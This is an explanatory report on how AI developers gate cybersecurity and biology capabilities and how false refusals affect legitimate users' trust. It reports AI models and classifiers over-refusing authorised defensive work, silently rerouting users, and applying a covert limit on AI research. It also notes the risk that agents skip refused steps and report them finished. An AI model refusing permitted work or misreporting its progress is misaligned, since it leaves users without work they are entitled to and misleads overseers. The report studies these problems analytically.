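# Access gating for powerful AI capabilities and its effect on legitimate users' trust

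## What access gating is and what trust means between a lab and its users

Access gating is how developers of artificial intelligence (AI) decide who may use a given capability of a model, and for what purpose. The term covers any rule or mechanism that limits use in this way, from a clause in a usage policy to a decision to keep a model in-house. Developers apply it mainly to cybersecurity and biology, because an answer that helps a defender or a scientist in those fields can help an attacker just as much. Requests for such answers are called dual-use requests.

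A company hires a security tester to attack its payment system and gives her written permission. A scanner reports a flaw, and before the engineers drop other work to fix it, she wants to know whether an intruder could exploit it. She asks a model to reproduce the flaw, and the model refuses. She is a legitimate user because her purpose is lawful and the system's owner has authorised it. But a thief would have typed much the same request, and nothing in the wording proves who wrote it. This is a false refusal, in which a model or a filter attached to it declines a legitimate request. She can now apply to the developer for wider access and show who she is, disguise the request, or use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's permission or monitoring. Her choice depends partly on the gate and partly on what she thinks of the company that runs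 it.

### The gates, from loosest to strictest

The loosest restrictions are blanket limits, which apply to every user of a model. A developer publishes a usage policy and trains the model to decline requests that break it. For example, OpenAI trained its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests such as stealing credentials, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026).

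A safety classifier is stricter. It is a separate automated system that screens requests or answers and can block them or reroute them to another model. For Claude Fable 5, a model open to the general public, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- prohibited uses, such as building ransomware;
- high-risk dual use, such as penetration testing (an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses) and writing exploits;
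- low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems;
- benign uses, such as fixing known bugs.

The classifiers are meant to block everything in the prohibited and high-risk categories. They also block many harmless requests, because Anthropic includes a wide "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. The tester's request counts as high-risk. Anthropic acknowledges that such work is part of a security professional's daily job and that only context separates legitimate requests from criminal ones, but it expects to keep blocking them until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be good actors.

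A vetted access programme supplies some of that context. It loosens certain restrictions for users who pass checks of identity, purpose or security. These programmes usually have tiers, each with its own permitted tasks, checks and conditions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers, and OpenAI runs two, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, above its standard service.

Under an invitation-only gate, the developer chooses the users. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Maintainers of open-source software could also apply for access. Most other people faced the strictest gate, no release, because Anthropic had no plan to make the model generally available.

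Developers can put several of these gates on one model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, as Anthropic explained after their launch in June 2026. Fable went to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos went to a few partners with fewer. Approval may remove one gate while another still causes refusals. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test on advanced requests such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them. With Daybreak Blue, the lower tier for vetted users, OpenAI removes the external safeguards, but the model still completed only 2.0% because its own training led it to refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and reserves for Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. The test covers only the most hazardous kind of request, so it provides little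 evidence about everyday defensive work.

### Why cybersecurity and biology

In both fields, protective knowledge and harmful knowledge are largely the same. OpenAI gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come before a repair or a break-in. A researcher writing in the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) ran into this problem when he asked Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, how a worm smuggled stolen credentials out of a victim's machine. He conceded that the question looks identical whether the person asking wants to detect the worm or write one.

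The harm could also reach people who had no part in the exchange. When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, it estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. This is the company's own figure, but the order of magnitude is plausible for firms whose software is widely used.

In cybersecurity, the owner of a computer system can authorise an attack on it and record the permission in a contract, but in biology nobody can consent on behalf of everyone a pathogen might reach. That may be why OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* admits only select institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and weighs their biosafety and security controls along with the intended use. Individuals, by contrast, can apply for the lower of OpenAI's cybersecurity tiers. OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weaponisation,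 even within the biology programme.

### Two kinds of trust

In "trusted access," trust means the developer's confidence that the user will not cause harm. Identity checks, monitoring and legal attestations all support that confidence. Users' trust in the developer is separate, and means their confidence that the company will treat them fairly, reliably and discreetly.

Fairness here is mostly procedural, meaning whether people judge that the developer decided neutrally, gave reasons, showed respect and let them put their case. Reliability means that the gate works as promised. SC Media, drawing on reporting by The Register, described over 30 complaints of wrongful blocks on Anthropic's Claude Code in April 2026, some from users whose approved exemptions the system did not recognise. A few dozen complaints cannot establish a failure rate, but an exemption that fails after approval harms users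 differently from an ordinary false refusal, because they have already done what the developer asked. Discretion matters because of data retention, in which the developer keeps prompts and answers to detect misuse. Anthropic requires it of nearly everyone in its verification programme, and a tester's prompts may describe a client's unrepaired flaws.

Trust also involves candour about limits. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew a policy that had covertly limited the use of Fable 5 for AI research, after what Fortune (2026) called a major backlash. A user who is refused at least knows that a gate exists. She cannot appeal against a hidden limit, and once she learns of one she has some reason to wonder whether there are others.

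A developer can trust a user without the user trusting the developer, and the reverse is also possible. A developer may be confident in a customer who resents having had to hand over her passport, and an applicant it rejects may still think the procedure is sound.

### Cooperation as evidence

Gates work better when users help, and much of that help is voluntary. Cooperation means the things a user does of her own accord so that the gate can function. Five of them leave traces that an outsider can observe:

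- She applies for access, where she could have reworded the request or gone elsewhere.
- She states her true purpose and proves her identity. Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie.
- She accepts monitoring, including data retention, and gives up zero data retention (an arrangement under which the developer keeps nothing) if she had it.
- She stays within scope. OpenAI confines Daybreak to systems that the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test, and forbids her to pass the access on.
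- She reports faults. OpenAI asks approved users who meet an unexpected block to send the exact message, the time and a redacted description of the task, and Anthropic takes reports of ways around Fable 5's safeguards.

Acts such as handing over a passport or a client's code are better evidence of trust than stated attitudes, because they expose a person to loss if the developer turns out to be careless. Posting a complaint or praise on a forum takes only a minute. The opinions that reach the public are also selected, since angry users post and companies choose which customers to quote. For example, the chief technology officer of SpecterOps, a security firm, praises GPT-5.6-Cyber warmly in OpenAI's launch announcement, but OpenAI chose the quotation.

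Users' actions can still be misleading evidence of trust. They may apply for access because an employer ordered it or because no other model can do the job. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), which shows that they wanted the model but not what they thought of Anthropic. Cooperation is the strongest evidence of trust when the user had a real alternative.

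### From structured access to tiers

The idea predates the programmes. In January 2022, Shevlane's *Structured access* proposed that developers offer controlled, arm's-length interaction with their systems instead of distributing them openly. Under this approach, the developer restricts what people can do with the system and stops them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Developers who release a model's weights openly lose the means to do either.

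OpenAI's special access for the life sciences followed in 2025. On 5 February 2026 the company launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot that gave more permissive cybersecurity help to users who passed identity checks and offered still more capable models by invitation only. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April. A week later OpenAI added tiers and a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. On 16 April Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with real-time classifiers and an early, single-level version of its Cyber Verification Program. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, when Glasswing had grown to more than 200 companies and governments. OpenAI introduced Daybreak Blue and Red on 10 August. On 6 October Anthropic opened its three tiers and moved the existing Glasswing members into the highest. Within eight months, both companies had come to offer a public model with strong limits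 and graded exceptions to those limits.

### Two rival claims

Critics of broad limits argue that they erode trust that developers could have built. Security professionals are used to proving their authority with contracts and scope documents. A blanket limit gives them no way to present that proof, so being honest about their purpose doesn't help them get access. They learn to hide their purpose or they leave, and the developer loses people who could have reported where its safeguards misfire. Attackers, meanwhile, can choose a tool without restrictions.

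The best measurement on this side is *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 2,390 requests from a sanctioned competition in which student teams defend live systems. Three models from 2024 refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned an authorisation or a defensive role, against 11.6% of the rest. Students may have mentioned their role mainly when asking for something sensitive, which would explain part of the gap. When the researchers removed the mention, refusals on the same tasks fell to 13.7%, but they appear to have rewritten only requests that the models had already refused, some of which might have passed on a second try anyway. The study also didn't measure what the students thought or did after a refusal. Still, the results suggest that disclosing a role or authorisation can make a refusal more likely, which would give sensible users a reason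 to stop disclosing it.

Supporters of the limits reply that they provide time and safety without burdening users too much. Anthropic says Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Attackers could exploit each one until someone fixes it. Anthropic also expects cheap models with similar abilities soon, so a head start would help defenders most now. The independent developer Simon Willison (2026) took the same side on launch day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. An Anthropic product manager told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative with Fable 5 at launch, which implies that it could loosen the limits later. Verification was also quick for some users. The researcher at AppSec Santa applied at noon,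 was approved by 3:27 that afternoon, got an answer to the question Claude had refused, and concluded that the block had been right. The security blogger Helton waited a few days, as he describes in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. Both men were approved, however, and people who were not might judge the delay differently.

Both camps want some gates. OpenAI agrees with Anthropic that defenders have little time, and concludes that as many of them as possible need access quickly. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported that in April OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, while about 40 organisations had Mythos Preview. It quoted an OpenAI researcher as saying that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers". The camps disagree about how many legitimate users a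 limit should affect, for how long, and whether those users' trust recovers. If the tester comes back once a suitable tier opens, the developer has gained time and lost little. But the new tier doesn't help her if she has already moved her work to an open-weight model, and the developer's records won't show the loss because they list only the people who applied.

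## Why limits applied to everyone block legitimate work

A security tester's contract determines whether she may attack her client's payment system. When she asks an AI model to reproduce a flaw in that system, her request goes through two checks before she gets an answer, and neither has access to the contract.

### Two checks and a missing fact

The first check is the model's own training. Developers train a model to decline examples of harmful requests, and it then also declines requests that resemble them. In their study of a student cyber-defence competition, Campbell and colleagues examined what kind of resemblance matters. They built several predictors of refusal and measured each one's AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A predictor based only on whether a request contained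 attack vocabulary or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572. Another used embeddings, numerical summaries of a text's overall meaning, and scored 0.827. So the models were probably reacting more to what a request was about than to single words. This is less crude than a list of banned terms, but it doesn't help the tester much, because a request to confirm an attack and a request to carry one out are about the same thing.

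The second check is the safety classifier, which can intervene even when the model would answer. For GPT-5.3-Codex, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors look for suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, an older and less capable model. Developers can see the switch in their request logs and report it as a mistake. For Claude Opus 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus* in the newsletter The Batch, a probe reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a request) and passes on anything it flags. Exchanges flagged as cybersecurity risks then go to Claude Opus 4.8.

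A probe like this uses more than the wording of a request, but the request doesn't establish whether the system's owner has authorised the tester. She can say she has permission or paste in her contract, but a thief can make the same claim or forge a contract. Surrounding material helps somewhat. A company's whole codebase with years of history makes an innocent explanation more likely, although people steal codebases too. A more intelligent model would make fewer mistakes about what a request means, but it would still have to guess whether the person was allowed to make it.

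OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares GPT-5.5's responses to the same request from a user with default access and from a user whom OpenAI has vetted. The two cases differ only in what OpenAI knows about the account. The request asks for a working demonstration of a published vulnerability, with documentation. OpenAI presents this as a way to check a repair in an authorised environment, but the request mentions neither the repair nor the authorisation. With default access, the user gets either a notice about possible cybersecurity risk or a refusal with an offer of safer help, such as a version scanner or rules for detecting the attack. With vetted access, the model builds a vulnerable test server and a working exploit and documents both.

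The notice directs the user to the vetted programme, but first suggests that she rephrase the request if the flag seems wrong. This is odd advice from a security control, because an attacker can reword a request as easily as the tester can. It also teaches the tester that her choice of words matters more than the truth about her purpose.

The second pair of answers responds to a request to try the exploit on a live target. The vetted version of GPT-5.5 declines and offers a plan for checking systems that the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group after stronger verification, builds the attack and tries it on a local test copy. The request names a web address but doesn't state who owns it, so even at this level OpenAI has verified the user but has no proof of who owns the target. OpenAI seems aware of this gap, because it makes wider access depend on being more confident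 about which systems people are targeting and whether the work is authorised. Because OpenAI chose the examples, they show how the gating works but aren't evidence of how often it makes mistakes.

### Most blocks are mistakes when attackers are rare

How often a block is correct depends heavily on what share of requests are malicious. Suppose a developer receives 100,000 requests, 100 of them malicious, and its classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 2% of the legitimate ones. The classifier blocks 95 malicious requests and 1,998 legitimate ones, so about 4.5% of its blocks are correct.

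The share of blocks that are correct is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the share of requests that are malicious, *d* is the share of malicious requests that the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly flags. The table holds *d* at 95% and varies *b* and *f*.

| Malicious requests in 100,000 | Legitimate requests wrongly flagged | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
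|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | about 10 | 2,000 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 2% | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 950 | 1,980 | 32% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 95 | 200 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 950 | 198 | 83% |

Better detection hardly changes the result. If the classifier in the original example caught all 100 malicious requests, the share of correct blocks would rise only to 4.8%. For half of the blocks to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in a thousand legitimate requests, the same as the rate of malicious requests.

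A block is therefore weak evidence against the person who receives it. In the original example, 21 of every 22 blocks stopped a legitimate request, so a developer that counts a block against the account will mostly penalise innocent users. For example, OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex could cut an account off from the model until its owner joined the vetted programme. OpenAI acknowledged that joining might not suit everyone and planned to check single requests instead of accounts in most cases.

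Blocking still stops 95 of the 100 malicious requests. There are about 21 wrong blocks for each correct one, so blocking is worthwhile if a malicious answer would do, on average, more than 21 times the harm of a wrong refusal. The limit is easily justified if a wrong refusal takes an hour of a tester's time and a malicious answer leaves a hospital without its records for a week. Persistent attackers can try again, and if each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, 14 attempts would give them better than even odds. In practice, a reworded request often fails for the same reason as the original. Repeated flags also give the developer reason to investigate an account, although a tester who follows the advice to rephrase will be flagged repeatedly too.

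It is harder to judge how much harm the block prevents, because an attacker who can get the same answer elsewhere loses only a little time. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, where dedicated teams monitor and block them, and that open-weight models are only a few months behind. He wants developers to make cyber capabilities widely available in closed models while keeping the monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response. But attackers may be staying away from closed models because of the monitoring and blocking, in which case their behavior today is poor evidence of what they would do once the blocking stopped.

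Saxe is thinking mainly of skilled teams, which he believes can already break into any organisation they want. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier worries about unskilled people. In Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), he points out that any doctor could explain how to poison someone without leaving a trace, and that murderous doctors are rare because their long training also instils a moral code. An AI adviser gives the ability to people who never had the training. They also seem less likely to set up their own model after a refusal. If so, a blanket limit protects much more against unskilled attackers than against organised ones. Its value then depends on how much damage an unskilled person could do with a full answer, which is probably more in biology than in most everyday hacking.

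### Refusals in a student competition

The base-rate example assumes an error rate, but Campbell and colleagues were able to estimate one for real defensive requests. They studied the 2025 National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where everyone had permission, so any refusal was a false one. They counted 291 refusals in 2,390 requests, or 12.2%, with each request a single exchange with one of three models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, 6.6%.

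Refusal rates differed much more by task. They were 43.8% for system hardening (tightening a machine's settings against intruders), 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment, 18.9% for incident response and zero for log analysis, which shares little vocabulary with attacking. The hardening rate is surprising because hardening is about the most purely defensive task on the list. Requests that contained one of eleven words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest.

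The researchers suggest two reasons why models refused more often when a request stated authorisation. A justification may lead the model to treat the request as sensitive, or the model may have learned that attackers often claim to be security researchers. Both are plausible, and the second would be reasonable behaviour for a system that can't check the claim. Models refused 50.0% of requests that combined attack vocabulary with a statement of authorisation, against 28.7% of those with the vocabulary alone. The 50.0% figure deserves little weight because, working backwards from the published percentages, it represents roughly five refusals in about ten requests. The broader comparison between requests with and without such a statement rests on about 130 requests that had one, which is enough to take seriously but not to pin down the size of the effect.

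The researchers also treat their refusal rates as upper bounds, because their software could overcount. It looked for set phrases, including warnings that something "could be used for" harm, so it could count a helpful answer with a caution attached as a refusal. When three of the researchers read 200 replies themselves, they judged 35% to be refusals, while the software had found 50%. Those 200 replies can hardly be typical of the whole set, in which the software found only 12.2% to be refusals, so the check doesn't yield a corrected overall rate. Some of the refusals are also easier to understand than the word "defensive" suggests. One student asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train a team. The student had permission, but a cautious stranger might also have refused.

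Newer models have since replaced all three, so the figures may not hold for them. Later models may read context better, but the 2026 classifiers cause additional refusals that a study of the models' own replies doesn't cover. Campbell and colleagues also expect more problems when AI agents do defensive work by themselves. A student can reword a refused request, but an agent may skip the step and report that it has finished. Its standing instructions will often describe it as an authorised security agent, which their evidence suggests could make refusals more likely. They didn't test this. They also don't report whether teams that met more refusals scored worse in the competition, so the effect on the defence remains unmeasured.

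### Complaints and figures from 2026

For current systems, there are many user reports but far fewer measurements. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it warned that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and would sometimes block benign requests. Complaints followed within days. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes a bug report by Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation. He wrote that the classifier silently switched him to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of nearly every session on his account, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". Something other than his words presumably triggered it, but the cause isn't clear from his report. A user who doesn't notice such a switch may also blame the better model for the weaker one's answers.

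The Register also fairly pointed out, in Anthropic's defence, that with an estimated 18 to 30 million users, blocking even a small percentage leads to many complaints. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the company was working to reduce false positives as fast as possible, but that users might see more of them while it adapted its classifiers to new threats.

Benchmarks give a more systematic view because their questions have no harmful intent behind them. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, also in The Batch, describes how Fable 5's safeguards distorted independent tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, moving it from second place to 94th. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0%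 overall. If the overall figure is a plain weighted average, the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. Exams contain far more advanced science than ordinary use does, so 15% is no guide to the average customer's experience, though it may be a better guide to a working scientist's.

In July, journalists interviewed security professionals about AI refusals. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) and Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* appear to draw on the same interviews, so they count as one source. The professionals complained mainly of inconsistency. The same request might get a full answer one day, a trimmed one the next and then a refusal, even for verified users. Chris Thompson, who runs the security firm RemoteThreat, described limits that changed almost daily and time lost negotiating with the model, which he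 said was pushing serious researchers towards open-weight models. An unnamed researcher at a smartphone component maker said that, outside Anthropic's verification programme, the tools became almost useless once they detected security work.

Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, explained that a researcher can hardly confirm that a bug is dangerous without trying to exploit it. The suspected flaw may be practically unreachable or depend on a rare configuration. A model that finds possible bugs but refuses to test them therefore leaves engineers with a list they can't prioritize. But Giuseppe Cali, another researcher, told the interviewers that he uses AI to understand code and build supporting tools and finds the bugs himself, so a block on exploit writing hardly affects him.

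Inconsistency probably damages trust more than strictness does. A tester who knows that a model will refuse exploit work can plan around it. If the model refuses only on some days, she can't promise a client a completion date. Refusals are worst in the middle of an incident, as happened to OpenCode, an open platform, after attackers obtained its keys to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google services. 72news.ru's *Нейросети отказались расследовать хакерские атаки из-за систем защиты* (2026), relaying an Axios report, quotes the project's co-founder Dax Raad, who said the attack went on for two days without a break. Leading models helped with the investigation at first, but they began to refuse once the team uploaded code that might be malicious, even though the investigators' purpose hadn't changed. OpenCode had to get special access from OpenAI to carry on.

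*The safety penalty*, an opinion piece by Talos, the security research group at the networking company Cisco, describes the time lost when a refusal forces an analyst to do the work by hand. It gives no refusal rates but recommends that security teams record their own. If several teams published theirs, they would supply data that nearly all of this testimony lacks.

Developers' published figures leave the same gap. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced biology-related fallbacks (switches to a less capable model) by about 85% in the company's own testing. The announcement doesn't give the starting level, so readers can't tell how many legitimate requests still fail. If Anthropic judged the update safe, it now considers most of the requests that used to trigger a fallback acceptable to answer. For cybersecurity, *Claude Debuts Another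 Opus* reports only that Opus 5 falls back less often than Fable 5. OpenAI expected its rerouting on GPT-5.3-Codex to affect "a very small portion of traffic".

A classifier can block a very small portion of traffic and still make tools almost useless for some legitimate users. Suppose that 2,000 of the 99,900 legitimate requests in the earlier example come from security professionals, and that the classifier blocks 90% of those and only 0.2% of the rest. That makes 1,996 wrong blocks, or 2% of all legitimate requests. The overall average hides the much higher error rate for the people a vetted programme is meant to win over. To show how it treats them, a developer would have to publish error rates by occupation or by task, as the competition study did.

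### How a refusal is worded

If wrong refusals are unavoidable, developers might at least make them less offensive. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Let Them Down Easy!* with 480 people in the United States, recruited through the online platform Prolific. Each participant asked chatbots eight prepared questions, four with an assigned innocent motive and four with an assigned malicious one. A participant might ask how to light a fire without matches as a camper or as someone who wants to destroy evidence. Depending on the group, either the innocent or the malicious questions got full answers and the others got some form of refusal. Participants rated each reply on seven-point scales, which produced 3,840 sets of ratings.

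There were four kinds of refusal: a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, an offer of related information instead, and what the researchers call partial compliance, which meant giving general information without usable detail and without disclosing that anything was withheld. The table shows the average scores for a full answer and how much each kind of refusal changed them.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Willingness to use again | Transparency | Frustration |
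|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.49 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Flat refusal | −3.45 | −2.98 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with a reason | −2.68 | −2.19 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Refusal with an alternative | −2.74 | −2.25 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Partial help | −1.41 | −1.21 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

Partial help did less than half the damage of a flat refusal on all four measures. The researchers estimate that it beat a flat refusal by about 2.4 points of satisfaction for people with an innocent motive, who are closest to legitimate users, and by about 1.7 points for people with a malicious one. Motive by itself explained almost none of the variation in ratings. People liked getting an answer whether or not they should have had one, so a developer can't judge a safeguard by user satisfaction alone. Zheng and colleagues also found that nine language models seldom gave partial help. This may be partly because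 the reward models that developers use to score answers during training often ranked it last among the refusals.

These results may not transfer well to professionals. The questions were everyday ones, such as how vaccines work or how companies prevent network intrusions, and a general answer gives an ordinary person most of what they want. The tester needs to know whether one particular flaw in one particular system is exploitable, and she already knows the general information about flaws of that type. The participants were also playing roles, and the researchers couldn't confirm that they kept to them. Participants lost nothing when a chatbot refused, and each exchange ended after one reply. The survey asked whether they would use the chatbot again, which is a different question from whether they trusted its developer or would hand over a passport to get a better answer.

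The benefit of giving a reason probably does carry over to professionals. In the experiment, a reason raised perceived transparency by about 1.5 points compared with a flat refusal, and professionals have at least as much use for one as the public does. They can act on a reason if it tells them which part of the request caused the problem and what proof would change the decision. OpenAI's default answer to the exploit request is close to the third kind of refusal, since it declines openly and offers safer alternatives. That kind did no better in the experiment than giving a reason, but a version scanner is a more substantial offer than most participants received.

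Partial help is riskier for professionals because it hides the fact that the chatbot is withholding something. Participants rated it slightly more transparent than a refusal with an explanation, presumably because they didn't realise that anything was missing. A tester who runs the code she receives is more likely to find out, and she would then have the same reason to be suspicious as the researchers who discovered Fable 5's hidden limits. The result could be worse if she doesn't find out, because she might mistake a deliberately vague answer for the model's best attempt, conclude that nobody can exploit the flaw, and tell her client that the repair can wait.

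## How vetted access programmes admit users

A tester whose request fails can apply to a vetted access programme. Before relaxing any limits, the developer can check her identity, competence, authorisation and account security. Checking identity means confirming that she is who she claims to be and that her company exists. Competence means that she does security work, and authorisation means that she has permission from the owner of a particular system. Account security is protection against someone else using her login, because anyone who steals an approved account also gets its relaxed limits. Passing one check doesn't establish the others. A passport, for example, proves who she is but doesn't show that she has the system owner's permission.

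The two main programmes in cybersecurity, OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, combine these checks differently. Both companies change their rules often, sometimes within weeks, so the following describes the programmes as they worked in early December 2026.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI uses the name Daybreak for all its security tools, and Daybreak Red Team is easy to confuse with Daybreak Red. Daybreak Red Team is a product in which AI agents attack a customer's web application, confirm reported flaws and test whether a patch stops the exploit. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026), these tests run in isolated environments that limit which applications the agents can reach. Daybreak Red is an access tier for people who want to direct a model themselves.

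With standard access, any customer can model threats, review and patch code, and do general defensive work. Daybreak Blue adds malware analysis, incident response, checking patches and working out which reported flaws matter. Daybreak Red adds penetration testing and writing working exploits. The tester probably needs Red, because she wants to reproduce a flaw in a live payment system, and OpenAI gives penetration testing of live systems as an example of what GPT-5.6 Sol refuses even with Blue.

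An individual can apply only for Blue, and OpenAI sets out the steps in a fixed order:

1. She signs in to an account on an eligible paid plan and opens a checklist.
2. She turns on Advanced Account Security and registers at least two ways of signing in. One must be a physical security key, a small device that proves she is present.
3. She saves her recovery keys and signs in again. OpenAI has by now logged her out on every device and disabled her password and any codes sent by email or text.
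4. She verifies her identity and must be at least 18.
5. She chooses which physical key to use for Daybreak.
6. She checks whether OpenAI has approved her, which it may decline to do even if she has completed every step.

OpenAI accepts only security keys whose secret can't be copied to another device, and it checks each key's model using signed information from the key. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. These rules make it much harder for a thief to take over an approved account remotely, but a user who loses all her sign-in methods and recovery keys may lose the account for good, and support staff can't restore it. She accepts that risk, and pays for the plan and the key, before she knows whether OpenAI will admit her.

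OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a different path for organisations. Any employee can start the application, but an administrator must submit it. Persona, an identity-verification company, then emails the organisation's contact to confirm business details. After that, OpenAI itself checks eligibility and suitability, and tells the organisation which tier, models and users it has approved. Red requires a separate decision and single sign-on, a login that the organisation manages centrally. Governments have their own application form. The guide gives no target time for a decision.

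Each tier relaxes refusals on some models and leaves them unchanged on others. The table follows the latest version of OpenAI's overview.

| Model | With Daybreak Blue | With Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard refusals, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
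| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

An independent researcher therefore gets nothing extra on Astra or on any of the newer general models. OpenAI has a reason to be careful with Astra, whose release it delayed after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). But the rules for individuals have also tightened since August, when OpenAI's launch announcement offered both Blue and Red to "approved individuals and organizations". Red is now only for organisations, with exceptions for a few people.

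Some security researchers say that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* repeats this complaint from TechCrunch but doesn't include the number of researchers who share it. The table at least supports the claim that Blue is limited, since GPT-6 Sol is the newest general model on which Blue loosens restrictions for individuals.

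The benefit of Red access has also changed. An earlier specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed only 57.3% of OpenAI's advanced test requests, and security researchers who used it complained of persistent refusals. Its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completes nearly all of those requests. In OpenAI's own tests, it beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into exploits and at judging how serious new flaws were. It did worse than Sol on a combined test of finding and reporting flaws, partly because its reports were sometimes shorter. Sol also did best on the hardest exploit test at that test's standard length. For much of the work, then, the main benefit of Red was fewer refusals rather than greater capability.

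OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cybersecurity tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. If that is right, an organisation without the separate approval has a model that is less capable and refuses more often. OpenAI first gave access to a limited number of Red customers in November. By default, they can reach the model through the API (the interface for a customer's own software) only from network addresses they have registered.

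After approval, the owner of a company's workspace must enable Daybreak for chosen users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. For the API, an organisation owner must enable it for chosen projects, other than the default one every account starts with. The new settings can take 10 to 15 minutes to work. Codex users who sign in through ChatGPT must then switch on a Daybreak control, which is off by default. Some older models still apply an API customer's highest approved tier automatically, but from GPT-6.1 Terra onwards, requests without the right setting get standard refusals.

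These switches keep a company's ordinary traffic under the standard safeguards, which limits the damage if an employee or an AI agent misuses the wider access. They also make failures hard to interpret. OpenAI's onboarding guide warns that a refusal after approval could come from an eligibility problem, an old credential, the wrong model name or a policy limit. A tester may conclude that OpenAI has broken its promise when her own administrator has forgotten a setting, or waste time checking settings when the request was never allowed.

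### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic offers the same models, including Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, in all three tiers and varies the safeguards. A bug bounty hunter, who reports flaws to companies for a reward, can now use a Mythos model on an individual paid plan, although in April Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Individuals in Anthropic's programme can therefore use its most closely held line of models with some safeguards relaxed, whereas those in Daybreak get standard refusals on OpenAI's newest models.

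Individuals, however, can get only Defense Access, which covers incident response, malware analysis, and sorting and confirming vulnerabilities. Penetration testing and exploit development require Red Team Access. Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and the networks that move money between banks. Running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify an organisation for Specialized Access, and Anthropic expects most operators of critical infrastructure to need only Defense Access.

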